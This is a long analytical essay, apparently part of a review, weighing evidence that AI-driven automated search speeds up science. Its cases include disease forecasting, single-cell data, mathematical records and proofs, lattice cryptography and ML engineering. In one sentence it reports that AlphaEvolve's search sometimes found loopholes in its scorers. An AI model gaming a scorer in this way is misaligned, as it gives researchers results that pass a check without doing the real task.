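In a search for ways to forecast hospital admissions, each candidate takes 1.2 minutes to run on past data. If scoring each one meant waiting for next week's figures, testing them one at a time would take 2,000 weeks, or 38 years.

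Running tests in parallel saves time but weakens the search. If each test takes a week, testing 500 candidates ten at a time would take 50 weeks. Testing all 500 at once would take one week, but the search would become best-of-500, because no candidate could build on another's result. To search in hours, a field with slow tests first needs a quick substitute, such as past data or a simulation, that is accurate enough to rank the candidates correctly.

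## Evidence from scientific software

In all six of the paper's tests, the search could quickly score its results against a reference, such as records of a past epidemic or integrals the team had checked by hand. According to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File*, the team chose tasks where methods had recently been improving slowly, scientists had open questions, and at least one co-author could use the result. Most of the tasks were existing benchmarks, so we can learn little from them about problems for which nobody has built a scorer.

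### Combining single-cell data

Biologists have measured gene activity in hundreds of millions of single cells, and they have nearly 300 tools for combining data from different batches. OpenProblems, a public benchmark, compared 15 leading methods as of July 2025. It uses 13 measures and six human and mouse datasets containing about 1.75 million cells. Some measures score how well a method removes differences between batches, and others score how well it keeps real biological differences. The overall score is the average over all datasets and measures.

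Aygün and colleagues kept the six datasets for the final test. Each search scored its candidates on a separate, much smaller dataset, and the team chose each search's winner by that score. The test is demanding because a program that had merely adapted to quirks of the small dataset would probably do badly on the large ones.

When its prompt contained no research idea, ERA wrote a program that was similar to ComBat, the best published method on the leaderboard, and scored higher. When each prompt summarised one of the nine published methods, ERA's version outscored the original in eight cases. The best of these, a version of BBKNN (batch balanced k-nearest neighbours), scored 14 per cent higher than ComBat.

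BBKNN finds each cell's most similar cells in every batch and links them in a network. The published version compares cells using a compressed summary of their gene activity. ERA's version first runs ComBat on that summary to remove differences that affect a whole batch in the same way. The linking step then removes differences that are more local. The prompt had described only BBKNN, and the model added ComBat late in the search. When the researchers made the same change to the published BBKNN by hand, its score rose too.

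The 40 methods that beat the whole leaderboard came from these sources:

| Source of the idea | Methods tried | Methods above the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, or one published method | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of those 11 | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |

Of the 40 discoveries, 29 are pairings of the same 11 methods, so they are not 40 separate discoveries. Ideas from the human literature also did better than those from the AI co-scientist, which succeeded with only one of its 12 proposals. The search was good at developing ideas that people had already published, but these results are weaker evidence that AI can also supply the ideas.

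A referee who concentrated on this task made a similar complaint. The best method combined an existing one with the previous leader, and the referee would have preferred a completely different approach that did much better. The referee called the gains minimal for most of the winning methods and modest for the best, and doubted that the benchmark measures biology well. Aygün and colleagues regard combining methods as a strength. They list it among the paper's main contributions in their replies to other referees, and they compare it in the paper to the way scientists often work.

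The referee's objection matters more for whether ERA is original than for the claim about acceleration, because the result looks like an example of the alternatives that the authors say go untried because programming is slow. Both methods were public, and combining them improved performance by 14 per cent on the field's own benchmark, yet no entry on the leaderboard had done as well. Still, combining batches is a preparatory step, and biologists don't learn anything new about cells just from having a better way to do it.

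### Forecasting COVID-19 admissions

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub combines its teams' submissions into a single forecast, called the *ensemble*, which has long been the standard to beat. Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with the ensemble in a retrospective study of the 2024–25 season. The winning programs from the 14 searches described earlier make up a rolling model called Google Retrospective.

Over the whole season, the rolling model had an average weighted interval score of 26, against 29 for the ensemble (lower is better). It also did better than the ensemble in most states.

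The team also tested a wider range of methods on the same three forecast dates in April 2025. ERA first rebuilt eight of the Hub's models from their short public descriptions. Six of the rebuilt models beat the originals, and the other two lacked outside data that the originals had used. ERA then produced 26 hybrids. Fourteen strategies beat the ensemble: ten hybrids, two ideas from Deep Research, one from the AI co-scientist and one rebuilt model. These are the "14 models" in the paper's abstract, and they are different from the 14 programs in the rolling model.

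The best hybrid joined a model of how fast the infection spreads to a simple one based on what usually happens at that time of year. It scored 11.63, compared with 12.85 for the ensemble and 14.39 for the rolling model (lower is better). The rolling model, which had won the season by 11 per cent, did 12 per cent worse than the ensemble on these dates. When a referee asked why, the authors replied that they had chosen the dates blindly and happened to pick a period in which the rolling model did relatively poorly.

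That may well be true, because three dates are a small sample. They yield 624 forecasts (three dates, four weeks and 52 places), but the forecasts overlap and cover only six weeks of admissions. Admissions in neighbouring states also tend to rise and fall together, so one misjudged turn in the epidemic could decide the comparison. The reversal shows that the rolling model's lead was not steady and that anyone who relied on it in April would have done better with the ensemble, but not which of the two is better in general.

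The same caution applies to the 14 winning strategies, whose lead rests on the same three dates. With at least 34 strategies compared, a few would probably have beaten the ensemble by luck. The best hybrid has some further evidence in its favor, since it came second on the six weeks before the test, but the search had used those weeks to score its candidates.

### The problem of revised data

A more serious weakness of the season-long result is that ERA's programs worked from corrected hospital figures, whereas the Hub's teams had to forecast from the figures available at the time. Hospitals report late and revise their figures, so the published admissions count for a given week can change substantially afterwards. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the forecasts from the ERA team and checked how much this mattered.

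The forecasts were sorted by how much the latest available figure later changed. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the rolling model had a lower error than the ensemble.

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | Rolling model's error divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
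| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The rolling model and the ensemble did equally well where the figures were hardly revised. The rolling model's largest gains came where the ensemble had been working from badly wrong numbers. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of place and week account for 20 per cent of the total difference in score. In those nine, the ensemble's average error was 189 and the rolling model's was 88. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounts for 28 per cent of the difference, and holiday figures are especially prone to revision.

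Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains almost all of the gain, though their numbers are consistent with a small real gain. Across the 61 per cent of forecasts where the latest figure changed by no more than 10 per cent, the rolling model was still 6 per cent ahead. Some of that lead may also come from revisions, and it shrinks to 2 per cent if the changes are measured in admissions instead of percentages. Aygün and colleagues had mentioned in their methods that they ignored possible differences in the data available on each date, but they evidently underestimated the effect.

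The ensemble presumably had the same handicap on the three April dates. If so, the 14 strategies' lead is less certain than it looks, and the rolling model lost despite having better data.

On this evidence, ERA roughly tied with the ensemble in 2024–25 rather than clearly beating it. Bracher and Funk still consider that impressive. The ensemble combines the work of dozens of expert teams, and the argument's first premise requires only that search reach expert level quickly.

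### Forecasts made in advance

A forecast submitted before the outcome is known cannot use figures that were corrected later. In the 2025–26 season, the Google team entered the public forecasting hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) and *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) both list Google's flu model among the contributors, so the team was submitting forecasts during the season.

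*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts that "consistently matched or outperformed" the hubs' ensembles. Dorfman and Brenner add that Google's entry had the best average accuracy that season for all three diseases. Both accounts come from the developers, but Bracher and Funk accept the result and call the real-time performance convincing.

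The method had changed since the retrospective study. Instead of picking one winning program every two weeks, the team combined several programs that the search had written, using different methods, into its own ensemble. As Bracher and Funk point out, the new result therefore doesn't validate the old 11 per cent figure. It is, however, better evidence than the old result. The system also coped with RSV, which had little past data to learn from.

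Earlier seasons help show how unusual this is. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) ranked the entries in the CDC's flu forecasting challenge. One entry beat the ensemble in the first season, and four did in the second. Only six of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season, while 12 of 18 did in the second. Beating the ensemble for one disease in one season is therefore a good result but not a rare one. Leading for three diseases at once is much harder to attribute to luck, although one team's methods may suit all three for the same reason.

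This result covers only one season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that performance varied from season to season and that no type of model was consistently the best, though the CDC's ensemble stayed among the top performers. Two more seasons near the top would make the case much stronger.

For the claim about acceleration, wider coverage may matter more than accuracy. Martinson and colleagues argue that forecasting depends on experts who build and adjust each model by hand, which makes it hard to cover smaller areas or new diseases. If automated search can produce models as good as the experts' models, public health agencies could have forecasts for many places that now have none. We can't tell from the hubs' scores whether this will happen, because they cover only diseases and places that experts already forecast.

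### The other four tests

GIFT-Eval, the benchmark for general time series, has 28 datasets from seven domains, with readings taken at intervals ranging from seconds to years. ERA first wrote a separate program for each dataset. On average, these programs did better than every entry on the leaderboard of 18 May 2025, including large neural networks trained in advance on many other series.

The team then asked for one general program that used only basic software libraries. This is the program whose error fell to 0.734 after people helped it. It forecasts a series in layers, starting with the general level, then the trend, the seasonal pattern and the effects of particular dates, such as public holidays in six countries. It subtracts each layer before forecasting the next, and finally corrects what is left over. Aygün and colleagues call it highly competitive on the May 2025 leaderboard.

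The first version of the paper described the time-series software as "state-of-the-art". A referee objected that the leaderboard was out of date and that several strong methods had appeared since. The referee also pointed out that the test covered only single-number forecasts, not how well a method quantifies its uncertainty. The authors first defended the old leaderboard as a stable point of comparison, because the benchmark's organisers had since changed its data and rules, partly to deal with leaked test data. They withdrew the "state-of-the-art" claim after the referee raised the matter again.

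The benchmark receives about four new entries a month, so a lead can disappear long before a journal publishes the result. This makes the paper's wording awkward, but it also shows how quickly people were already improving methods on this task without ERA.

The remaining tests get one short paragraph in the main text of the paper, with the details in a supplement:

- **Aerial images.** The search for a program that labels land cover, described earlier, reached a score of 0.815.
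- **Zebrafish brain activity.** The program has to predict activity across the whole brain of the fish, on a benchmark called ZAPBench.
- **Difficult integrals.** The program has to evaluate integrals that defeat standard numerical methods. ERA's program solved 17 of the 19 that the team had held out.

Aygün and colleagues report expert-level performance on all three. A draft of the abstract from April 2026 called the software for them "state-of-the-art", but the published version calls it "expert-level". The result on integrals is easy to understand and hard to dismiss, though the sample is small. With 17 successes on 19 problems, the true success rate on similar integrals could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly 100 per cent.

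### What the referees made of the tests

The referee who said that five of the six tasks were predictive modelling accepted that the integrals came closer to scientific inference, at least computationally. The authors agreed that the tasks were mostly prediction and optimisation, and said they had chosen them because such tasks allow a direct comparison with people. They also cited their later work on cosmic strings and the simulated zebrafish circuit as examples of genuine discovery. The referee replied that papers that had not been peer reviewed were not quite enough to support such broad claims.

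Prediction is a fair test of a claim about scorable fields only. The objection is stronger against extending the results to science in general, because a system could do equally well on all six tasks without proposing a theory.

The referees disagreed about whether the code was adequate. The first submission included the programs that ERA had found but not the search algorithm that found them. After the authors added it, one referee found a basic example easy to run, and another thought the code sufficient for new applications. Others considered it inadequate for reproducing the results, for the reasons given in the previous section. One also noted that results that depend on a company's private language model are hard to reproduce without all the prompts and settings.

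Bracher and Funk independently checked one of the six results, and their analysis changed it considerably. They re-analysed forecasts that ERA had already made and did not run the search again. They found the problem only after publication in *Nature*, which is a reason for some caution about the other five results, since specialists have not scrutinised those in print in the same way.

### How much the search contributes

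The published paper compares tree search with best-of-N on single-cell data and flu forecasts. The team tested five language models, three of them from companies other than Google. Best-of-N had 1,000 attempts and tree search had 128.

| Language model | Single-cell, best-of-N | Single-cell, search | Flu, best-of-N | Flu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
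| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

Higher scores are better for single-cell data, and lower scores are better for flu. Scores typically vary between runs by about 0.01 for single-cell data and about 1 for flu. The search clearly does better with both Gemini models and with Mistral Medium. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the differences are too small to mean much. GPT-5 without search got the best single-cell score.

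All of these scores come from the data used to select the programs, so they don't show how well the programs would do on held-out data. But they suggest that ERA's results don't depend on Google's own models, and that a good enough model relies less on the search. The authors expect tasks that were once difficult to become easy in this way.

This only slightly weakens the larger claim. Best-of-N also needs a scorer, because nobody could read 1,000 programs to pick the best one. Even if better models make tree search unnecessary on some tasks, scorable tasks will still be the ones where generating thousands of programs is useful.

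### Later uses in prediction

Four of the five ERA manuscripts that Dorfman and Brenner announced in May 2026 apply ERA outside epidemiology. The most ambitious uses it to map carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 satellite measures the gas precisely, but only along a narrow path, and passes over each place every 16 days. ERA's program combines weather satellite images with other information to estimate the concentration over a wide area every ten minutes. The maps show higher concentrations over Los Angeles and a daytime dip as plants absorb the gas.

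Both patterns are expected, which is reassuring. But most of the estimates are for places and times without a direct measurement, so nobody can score them individually, and confidence in the maps has to come from the places where the satellite did pass.

Another manuscript, by Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider, is on forecasting runoff, water that flows off land into rivers. A third is more about design than prediction. In it, ERA searched for the solar panel shapes that capture the most energy and arrived at a fan made of 500 triangles.

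The last case is a forecast of monthly retail sales in the United States. ERA's program uses economic indicators, Google search trends, past sales and surveys of consumer sentiment. Dorfman and Brenner report that it did at least as well as a commercial consensus estimate and a forecast from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Economic figures are also revised after publication, and Bracher and Funk name macroeconomic forecasting as a field with the same problem. The comparison is therefore fair only if the program was given the figures that forecasters had at the time.

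## Evidence from mathematics and cryptography

If easy checking speeds up any field, it should speed up mathematics. A computer can often check a proof, or whether a graph has a certain property, exactly and in seconds or minutes, without waiting for new data. The result also stays correct, whereas the right answer to a forecast of hospital admissions can change after scoring because hospitals revise their figures. A record-breaking construction counts even if a program found it by luck.

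### Graded scores and pass-or-fail checks

The goal of some problems is to find the largest or smallest possible object of some kind, and the object's size can serve as a *graded score*. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them, and the aim is to find one with 50 vertices and as many edges as possible, but no triangles or loops of four edges. A program can start with a random graph, add or remove an edge, and keep the change if it raises the score, which is the number of edges minus a penalty for each triangle or four-edge loop.

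Finer scoring can help. One of their problems asks how many cylinders can all touch one another. The search worked better and faster with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the obvious score, the number that touch. Presumably the distance-based score rewarded the program for moving two cylinders closer together before they touched.

A proof gets a *pass-or-fail check* instead of a numerical score. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write out every definition and step, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the result. The kernel can confirm that a proof is right, but it can't rank two failed proofs by how close they came.

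Automated search saves time by keeping partial progress. If a program needs five improvements and the only check is pass-or-fail, an attempt that gets four right fails just like one that gets none, so the search cannot keep that progress and saves no time.

Splitting a proof into intermediate results, called lemmas, gives some measure of partial progress. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), a summary of work by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, describes an agent that proposes proof strategies and checks each step in Lean. The agent solved nine of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. But the number of lemmas proved is a poor guide to how much work remains, since the last lemma may be as hard as the theorem.

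### Better constructions

FunSearch had its best-known success on the cap set problem, which the card game SET illustrates. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, each feature comes in three versions, and certain triples of cards form a "set". The largest collection of cards with no set in it has 20. Mathematicians want to know how fast this maximum grows as the number of features rises, and any large collection with no set gives a lower bound. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that FunSearch's constructions led to the largest improvement in that bound in 20 years. AlphaEvolve later found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in that setting for 56 years.

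These are single successes, which a company might pick from many failures. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the Fields medallist Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and published the failures too. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight.

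A match is weaker evidence than an improvement, because the language model may have been trained on the published solution. But some of the known solutions could not be improved. The team also chose mostly problems that it could restate as bounds on a number, which suits a search with a graded score.

Many of the improvements were slight, as with Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. The team worked with grids that wrap round at the edges and have *p* points along each side, where *p* is a prime. In three dimensions, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points. For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. Mathematicians had already found the first two terms, with an uncertainty that grows in proportion to *p*, so AlphaEvolve improved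 only the smallest part of the formula.

Two other Google systems completed this result. Deep Think proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean code. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, and beating the published bound for one inequality cost a few dollars in language-model fees. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His figure and the ERA team's "weeks or months" are both estimates rather than measured times.

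Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the particular problem used it. When they asked for small Nikodym sets, close relatives of Kakeya sets, the search stalled well short of the best known size. After they told it only that this size was possible, it improved at once and eventually matched the record. They also had to design scorers carefully, because the search sometimes found loopholes in them.

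They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. This supports the ERA team's argument about alternatives that scientists never get round to trying, but it also suggests that such alternatives mostly yield small gains.

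### Records in the degree-diameter problem

A public table of records for the *degree-diameter problem* provides evidence about a whole class of problems. The problem is to find the largest graph in which each vertex has at most a given number of edges (the degree) and can reach every other vertex within a given number of steps (the diameter). With degree 3 and diameter 2, a vertex can reach at most three others in one step and six more in two, so the graph can have at most ten vertices. A ten-vertex graph exists, which settles that case. Most larger cases remain open, and the table lists the largest known graph for 126 combinations of degree and diameter. A computer can check a new entry by counting edges and steps.

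DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, counted 192 record replacements between the start of 2026 and 7 October, across 80 of the 126 combinations. The first replacement in each of those 80 beat a record from before 2026, so the other 112 beat records set earlier the same year.

That pace is remarkable, and it measures a field's output, not just the speed of single tasks. But as DeBardeleben points out, the log of earlier years is incomplete, and the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. Counting records also doesn't show how large each improvement is, so a graph with one extra vertex counts as much as one with a thousand extra.

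### The unit distance conjecture

One of the year's best-known results came in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably scaled grid gives more, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, although very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than this scaled grid.

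The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs at unit distance, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's scaled grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create more such pairs.

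OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

The problem has an obvious graded score, the number of unit distances in an arrangement, but a search guided by that score would probably have missed the construction that refutes the conjecture. For a million points, the new guarantee of n^1.014 is about 1.2 million unit distances, fewer than the roughly two million in a plain square grid. The guarantee exceeds the grid's count only beyond about 10^21 points, too many for a program to store.

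### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two different points can never land in the same place.

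On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, reproduces it. The point (x, y, z) goes to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and in every higher dimension, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

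Almost immediately, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz formally verified the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant separate from Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map.

That credit suggests that an AI model worked on a person's question, but it doesn't establish whether Fable ran its own search. Someone could devise a graded score for the task, for instance by counting the unwanted terms in the determinant, but a map with one unwanted term may be no easier to repair than one with twenty. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find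 it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero) lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians understand well. The zeros determine how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result, raising the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. A program can't use this share as a graded score for candidates, because each new figure needs its own proof. The improvement also didn't show that a full proof was near. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest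 problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before, but Alpöge released a full proof on 20 November.

Human direction played a larger part in this proof than in the year's other AI results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists another *Quanta* article that describes Alpöge and Claude working together repeatedly over months. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine. Alpöge says Claude then made a crucial suggestion late in the argument and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

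The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not release them. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier:

1. **Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean?** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
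2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two separate tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical. This rules out a hidden change to a definition.
4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted the proof.

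One of those checkers took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report. The faster one, con-leche, was partly Claude's work, as 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) points out. This is less of a worry because con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the other checkers reached the same result.

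The same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. Torres notes that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months checking the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The other proof was accepted in a day although nobody could read it, whereas Conrad's months of work on Masullo's readable draft had not produced a verdict.

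Mathematicians can accept a proof without understanding it, though. Alpöge's outline of the argument made no sense to experts in the field, and one told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human being could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The certification answers the objection about certainty, but not the one about understanding and responsibility. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that digesting the argument will take some time.

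Other AI proofs have been easier to learn from. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through an October proof of a weaker statement. The mathematician Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the unit distance proof had improved our understanding of discrete geometry.

### Was search the cause?

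These results are strong evidence that a field with exact checks that take little effort can move very fast, but much weaker evidence for the first premise of the ERA argument, that the speed comes from automated search. In the three famous cases, nobody has shown that a program reached the answer by gradually improving a graded score. The largest gains came from models that reasoned about a problem, with human input ranging from a single question to months of expert guidance. The gains were mostly small where a graded score clearly guided the search, as with AlphaEvolve.

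Search in a looser sense may still have helped with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 the company announced that its model had proved that a solution can break down in a finite time. According to OpenAI's account, which *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises, about 10,000 agents running at once reached a proposed solution in 88 hours. Writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and the company fed an intermediate result about simpler equations back into the effort.

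This huge parallel exploration built on partial results, as ERA does, but it progressed through proven statements instead of a rising score. How much people contributed is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's proof had been informed by private sessions in which Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on the problem with the company's tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

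A pass-or-fail check also makes it practical to try thousands of problems and keep the results that pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. They came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems, or about 11 for every family. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and most came from a single prompt, according to the *Quanta* article that Torres lists. This resembles best-of-N more than tree search, but the attempts are spread over many problems instead of one. DeBardeleben cautions that the results without a Lean version may still contain errors.

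Training on checkable problems, as verifier's law describes, may also have made the models better reasoners. If so, ease of checking would still explain the fast progress in mathematics, but the benefit would have come during training, before anyone posed a given problem, and it might extend to fields that machines cannot score.

### Attacks on cryptography

Cryptographers want to know how much computing it takes to break a system, but this number is harder to use as a score than the size of a graph. Nobody can run an attack on a full-strength key if it would take longer than the age of the universe, so researchers have to break smaller keys and extrapolate, or derive the amount of computing mathematically.

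HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers, was under consideration as a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. This is a severe loss because strength is an exponent. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work of breaking it from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64.

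The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Reviewers had missed the attack over two years, but they were presumably not working on HAWK full-time, so the two periods are not directly comparable. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The quick withdrawal suggests that they found the attack easy to confirm. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK.

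On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results about lattices that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and several systems meant to resist quantum computers rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The Record reported that Lean had checked the proofs (*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, December 2026).

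The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices with extra structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. Lean can confirm a theorem of this kind, but deciding whether the attack endangers the systems people use takes further analysis. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards based on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve.

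## Evidence from machine-learning research

Machine learning should suit automated search nearly as well as mathematics does. Its experiments run on computers, and many produce a single number as their result, such as a program's running time or the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts data. Small experiments take minutes or hours, though training a leading model takes far longer. Researchers also track the best models' capabilities from month to month, so one can look for a speed-up across the field.

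### Engineering at Google

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve also improved Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve wrote a simple rule for rating how well each machine suits a job, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models, and it has to cut large matrices into tiles that the chip can handle. Using only measured running times and no information about the hardware, AlphaEvolve found a way of choosing the tiles that made the kernel 23 per cent faster, on average, than the experts' way.

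Score validity is in little doubt here, because a faster kernel is what the engineers wanted. But the gains for the whole operation are small. At Google's scale, 0.7 per cent of all computing is worth a great deal of money, but it would take about a hundred gains of that size to double the company's capacity. A faster kernel also speeds up only the part of training that uses it. If that part took up a twentieth of the time, a kernel that ran 23 per cent faster would shorten training by a little under 1 per cent.

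### Speeding up a training script

In mid-2025, the best AI agents struggled to reproduce improvements that people had already made, even with detailed hints. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) takes its 19 tasks from a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, in the shortest time. In each task, an agent receives the script that once held the record and must reproduce the next record. Some versions include a hint, which can be as detailed as a description from a research paper.

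Anthropic's models have since improved steeply on a similar task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats for every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which amounts to a small automated search. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would take four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

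The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The contest scripts used by Zhao and colleagues probably had much less room for improvement, since people had been competing to improve them. The comparison between Claude and a person on the same code is still informative, but it would be more so if someone had also measured how much a person could speed it up in a week.

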